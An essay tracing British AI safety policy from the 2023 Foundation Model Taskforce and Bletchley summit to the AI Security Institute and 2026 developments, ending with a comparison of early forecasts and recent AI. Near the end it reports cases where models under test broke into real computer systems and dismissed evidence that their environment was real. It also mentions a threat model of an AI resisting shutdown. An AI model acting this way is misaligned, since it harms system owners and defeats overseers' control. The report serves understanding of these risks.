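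The White Paper also described a new Foundation Model Taskforce that would help build British capability in these models and secure their benefits, but it gave the taskforce no work on safety.

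## The 2023 turn to AI safety and what it owed to the earlier years

The government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce in spring 2023 to help Britain build and use large AI models. By November Rishi Sunak had turned it into the world's first government institute for testing whether such models were dangerous.

### April to November 2023

On 24 April the government gave the taskforce an initial £100 million. According to *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would invest the money in infrastructure for foundation models and in AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, promised that it would prioritise safety and reliability, so that the public and businesses would trust AI enough to adopt it. Ministers modelled it on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce. The new taskforce reported directly to the Prime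 Minister and the Technology Secretary, which gave it more direct access to Downing Street than the Office for AI or the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had.

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed the risks they had discussed, from disinformation to "existential threats".

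TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) adds that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from the economy to the risks. He persuaded each of them to let the government test new models before release. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that he also asked why the three had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. However, the well-known statement making that comparison came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it in advance, or the magazine's informants may have merged two conversations.

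In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models. His officials had agreed those words without settling what they meant. The officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because having them lets testers examine a system more deeply than they could by only exchanging messages with it. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property, and the government dropped the request. Under the eventual compromise, officials tested models on the companies' computers, with the companies agreeing not to log the tests and the testers agreeing not to enter classified information.

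Ian Hogarth, an investor who had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018, became chair of the taskforce on 18 June. The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research a "key focus" for the months before a global summit that autumn. Eight weeks earlier, ministers had emphasised national capability and public services. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe.

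The government published a new National Risk Register on 3 August. In the government's *Foreword*, the minister responsible named AI among the technologies bringing both opportunities and risks. But *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023) reported that officials now classed AI as a "chronic" risk, a category the register no longer assessed in detail. AI was therefore not among the 89 threats assessed in the register. Its short entry mentioned "a range of potential risks" and uncertainty about AI's effects, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security*.

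Darren Jones, a Labour MP, complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers did not know what to do about it, Tech Monitor reported. He wanted Sunak to set up a subcommittee of the National Security Council to track the danger. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience pointed out that AI could also cause sudden harm, for example by making accidents and cyber attacks worse.

Later that month the Commons science committee, which had heard Michael Cohen's warning about extinction in January, published an interim report on AI. The last of its twelve challenges for governments was the "existential challenge". *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024), a briefing for a meeting of officials and experts, records that the MPs asked for a bill on AI in the King's Speech that autumn. The speech made only a minor reference to the subject.

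On 12 September Hogarth told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he had recruited researchers with 50 years of combined experience in the most advanced AI. His main aim was "state capacity", meaning enough expertise inside government that it would not have to rely on companies "marking their own homework". The organisation was by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its advisory board included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the alignment specialist Paul Christiano and the head of GCHQ.

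The Government Office for Science then produced the most careful official assessment of the danger so far, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September. It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future AI could threaten humanity's existence if it were misaligned, misused or poorly controlled. Many of the experts thought this highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, an AI would have to gain control of critical systems, develop faster than the countermeasures against it and stop anyone from switching it off.

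The office gave no probability, but it reported that the experts' estimates for the first AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070, with some answering never. It cautioned that many of those who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally could not examine the systems. The paper carried a notice that it was not government policy, but Donelan told City AM's *No10* that it was "a watershed moment" and that no other country had formally summarised the risks.

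The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States, China and 26 other countries, along with the European Union, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, promising to work together to understand and manage the risks. They also supported an international scientific report on the most capable models. On the second day Sunak made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would test models before and after release for dangers ranging from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely". It was the first British public body with staff, money and an explicit instruction to study loss of control.

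Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, called the summit a major diplomatic breakthrough but thought it had not come close to solving every problem. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, saw "limited, but meaningful, progress". Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that the United States did not simply follow Britain's lead. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, used the summit to announce an American AI safety institute.

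### What carried over from the earlier years

Some of the people who shaped the new policy had been involved for years. Hassabis had met MPs in 2016 and peers in 2017, then advised the Office for AI. In 2023 he briefed Sunak on whether AI was an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

Matt Clifford had interviewed contributors to *Future Proof* for a podcast in 2021. According to TIME, he helped design the taskforce in spring 2023. He then became Sunak's representative for the summit and, shortly before it opened, wrote that he hoped it would be a "catalytic moment" for building expertise in governments around the world. Jade Leung, who had been on CLTR's board, left OpenAI in October 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer (Perrigo, 2024, *Jade Leung*).

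The experts ministers had formally appointed before 2023 had less influence on the turn to safety. The AI Council held its last meeting on 21 June, three days after Hogarth's appointment. Its members at that meeting (AI Council, 2023) included Nick Jennings and David Lane, who had both given evidence to the 2016 Commons inquiry, and Wendy Hall, who had co-written the 2017 growth review. Paul Scully, a technology minister, said that their terms had ended and that they could join a wider group of advisers. In *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, Scully (2023) described this group as separate from the taskforce, which would do the "critical work on AI safety".

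The AI Council, which predated the taskforce, may have helped to create it and shape its original purpose. In a December 2022 memo, the Council urged the government to act quickly to build national capability in foundation models, and its *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023) made the case at greater length. The taskforce of March and April 2023 closely resembled what the Council wanted, though the later change of focus to safety came from elsewhere.

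The CDEI's advisory board ended that September, within weeks of the announcement of the taskforce's board. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, said the advisory board members' fixed terms had expired. Ministers could have renewed them if they had thought the board useful for the new work. Computer Weekly reported that Neil Lawrence, the advisory board's interim chair, had "strong suspicions" about the change but said nobody had discussed it with him.

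The government did use other existing institutions and procedures in 2023. The Government Office for Science, which assessed the existential threat that year, supports the Chief Scientific Adviser, whose annual report had carried Beckstead and Ord's warning in 2014. AI's place in the Risk Register depended on the distinction between chronic and acute risks that officials had introduced in 2022. Ministers proposed a unit for assessing AI risks in the March 2023 White Paper, and according to Seger it was at work in the science department by January 2024. The unit gave the government a standing way to carry out the assessment it had promised in 2021.

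Several earlier proposals closely resemble what the government did in 2023.

| Earlier proposal | Nearest equivalent in 2023 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Huw Price's standing body on the long-term future of AI (2016) | The AI Safety Institute, permanent and inside government | The institute tests models itself and also covers present harms |
| The peers' global summit on AI ethics (2018) | The Bletchley Park summit | Bletchley concentrated on the most capable models |
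| Closer monitoring of AI progress (*Future Proof* and the National AI Strategy, 2021) | Tests of new models and a central unit for assessing risk | The tests depend on companies' consent |
| Monitoring who has powerful hardware (Shahar Avin, 2018) | No legal duty to report it | The government bought computers without requiring others to declare theirs |
| Computing power for safety research (*Future Proof*, 2021) | Priority access for the institute to a £300 million network of public computers | *Future Proof* had wanted academics to benefit too |

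The resemblances do not prove that anyone in 2023 took these ideas from the earlier documents. The announcements of April, June and November do not cite Price or the peers, and a summit is an obvious way to start work on an international problem. Different people could also have reasoned the same way. Like the peers, participants at the meeting for which Seger wrote her briefing thought that Britain was well placed to bring rival countries together, since China would probably not have come to a first summit in America.

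Baroness Warnock's inquiry into IVF, which the Oxford and Cambridge institutes had offered as a model in 2016, also came up again at the Lords hearing of September 2023. Hogarth admired the expertise the state had in Warnock's day. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, said that Britain had taken 12 years to pass a law after the first IVF birth and did not have that long for AI. Baroness Harding observed that Warnock was a philosopher, whereas Hogarth had no ethicist on his board. All three could have known this history without reading any evidence from 2016.

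Some of the earlier wording survived in 2023. The 2021 strategy had mentioned "extreme risks" from AGI, and the White Paper placed existential risk among the dangers of "high impact but low probability". In November the government combined the two ideas, calling loss of control the "most unlikely but extreme risk". But officials had mostly replaced the term AGI with "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the best available. The Government Office for Science argued that a focus on AGI might not be productive, because a model can be dangerous without matching people at everything. The strategy's phrase "more general AI" had already allowed for this. Yet Seger's summary of the strategy left out its passages on AGI, which suggests that even specialists did not treat them as the origin of the new policy.

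### Why the change came in 2023

The technology and the public reaction to it explain why ministers changed course between late April and mid-June 2023 much better than anything that happened between 2016 and 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The government announced the taskforce the day before GPT-4 came out, so GPT-4 cannot have caused the announcement, but ChatGPT could have. The AI Council wrote its memo in the month after ChatGPT's release.

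On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The statement of 30 May described reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, and its signatories included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of the leading AI companies. Beckstead and Ord had told the government in 2014 that experts disagreed about this danger. Now that the heads of these companies had publicly warned of it, a Prime Minister could do the same without seeming eccentric.

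Sunak's interest also mattered. In its *Business Appointment Application* (2025), ACOBA, the committee that advised on jobs for former ministers, called him "the driving force" behind the summit. Boris Johnson, by contrast, never held the technology summit he had announced in 2019. Sunak funded work on AI safety, gave it a chair with access to him, and spent his own time with the companies.

Sunak also wanted an international role for Britain. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, an essay from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, called the summit "something of a coup", because few people at the height of the Brexit crisis would have expected other countries to let Britain lead on AI. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government thought Sunak deserved credit for trying. Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, written after the summit, pointed to the attendance of the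 American vice president, Kamala Harris, and the European Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen. Their attendance made the summit a diplomatic success for its host, whether or not it made AI safer.

This ambition was older than the concern about safety. Ministers had been promising to make Britain a science superpower since at least 2021, and in April 2023 they presented the taskforce as part of that plan. Peers thought in 2018 that Britain could not match American spending, and focusing on safety gave ministers a way to lead without doing so.

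The earlier work probably mattered most once Sunak had decided to act. Hogarth needed people who already understood the technology and its dangers, and Britain had unusually many. The government had also said in a published policy that it took misaligned AGI seriously, so officials did not have to start from scratch in persuading departments to accept the idea. But a government without the 2021 strategy could still have hired researchers and called a summit after ChatGPT, much as the American government set up an institute.

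### Companies, longtermists and the charge of capture

Critics thought the wrong people had persuaded Sunak. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by the campaigning journalists of The Citizens, argued that large companies gain when the government worries about future machines, because this draws attention away from the harm their products already do and may lead to rules that keep out smaller rivals. It also complained that effective altruists had too much influence on the taskforce.

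The investigation reported that Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First. It also traced grants and jobs connecting Christiano and David Krueger, another taskforce researcher, to effective altruism funders. The science department did not answer the investigation's questions about how it would manage conflicts of interest below the level of the chair.

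These connections meant the taskforce needed strict rules, but are not evidence that anyone's advice was wrong or dishonest. Most people who understood the most capable models had worked for the companies or taken money from the small number of funders in the field. The advisory board also included the head of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, who had independent reasons to worry about cyber attacks and biological weapons. The Government Office for Science warned ministers in print about the companies' commercial motives.

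The dispute over model weights is also evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that the companies were directing officials. If they had been, officials would hardly have asked for the weights, which the companies least wanted to give. But the government gave way, and TIME reported that officials thought it more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to press for the weights and risk losing access. A regulator with legal powers would not have had to make that choice, so the better-founded complaint is that the institute depends on the companies it examines.

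Others objected to the summit's subject and guests. Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* described criticism, before the summit, of its "narrow cast list" and doom-laden focus. In the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, four national academies asked governments to address both the immediate effects of AI and the longer-term concern about existential risk. The institute's first remit covered both, since it included bias and misinformation.

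The question of Sunak's motives came up again in September 2025, when ACOBA considered his application to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic. He had never met the company alone while in office, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about it. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward, though it accepted that some of his policies might have benefited a company like Anthropic. It barred him from lobbying the government for the company until two years after he left office. Sunak said he would give his pay to charity.

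### From AI safety to AI security, 2024 to 2026

By late 2024 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their release. Its staff checked whether the models could help with weapons and cyber attacks, whether they could act without supervision, and whether users could get round their safeguards. The problem that Jennings had described to MPs in 2016 remained unsolved. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the tests could find dangers but could not rule them out.

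Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising "binding regulation" for the few companies that build the most powerful models. No such law had reached Parliament by January 2025. According to the New Statesman, Keir Starmer's cabinet agreed on its commitment to AI at a November 2024 meeting where Patrick Vallance, the science minister and former Chief Scientific Adviser, introduced Hassabis as a guest.

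The older bodies continued to shrink. In January 2025 the science department split up the CDEI's successor, as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2025) announced. Its work on AI assurance went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and its surveys of public opinion went to a digital inclusion team.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and promised that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech (Fortune, 2025). Hogarth said the institute had concentrated on security from the start, but Fortune pointed out that Sunak had also assigned it social questions and that it had invited grant applications on them.

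Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, considers the change of name to the AI Security Institute a sharp turn away from safety. She takes security to concern attackers and deliberate misuse, whereas safety also covers accidents and harm to society. She connects the new name with Britain's wish to keep in step with Donald Trump's administration, since both countries also refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit that month. Her argument is strongest on discrimination and other social harms. Loss of control did not disappear from the government's work in the same way. The institute still describes its task as understanding the risks of advanced AI, and in July 2025 the science department joined Anthropic, Amazon and a Canadian partner in a research project on safeguarding AI development.

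In January and February 2026 Lord Fairfax and Lord Hunt raised the dangers of superintelligence in the Lords. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, made part of their argument on 30 November, when he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) reports his warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, of the kind peers requested in 2020.

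Britain still has no statute on the dangers of advanced AI, and companies can still refuse to give the institute a model. CEPA, a Washington think tank, found in 2026 that governments respected the institute's work but that the institute could not impose decisions on anyone. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill that September. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026).

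### The early forecasts beside the AI of late 2026

Jennings told MPs in 2016 that general AI was very far off and that they would not have to worry about loss of control in their lifetimes. In 2018, peers also saw general AI as remote.

AI has since done things that few people would have called narrow. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved in six months, during a wave of results from AI.

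AI agents have also improved quickly at ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for the company's newest model.

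These systems still fall short of AGI in the strict sense. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Someone who said in 2016 that AGI would not arrive within ten years could therefore still claim to have been right.

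The claim about control has fared much worse. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The cases were far from the takeover in Graham Stringer's "Terminator" question, but they were very close to the problem Jim Dowd asked about, which was whether a learning system has learned what its makers intended.

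In hindsight, the survey figures that Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the MPs look more useful than the confident statements made alongside them. He cited a 10% chance of human-level AI in the 2020s. Three years of the decade remain, but a government that had planned for that chance would have begun research on controlling AI well before ChatGPT.
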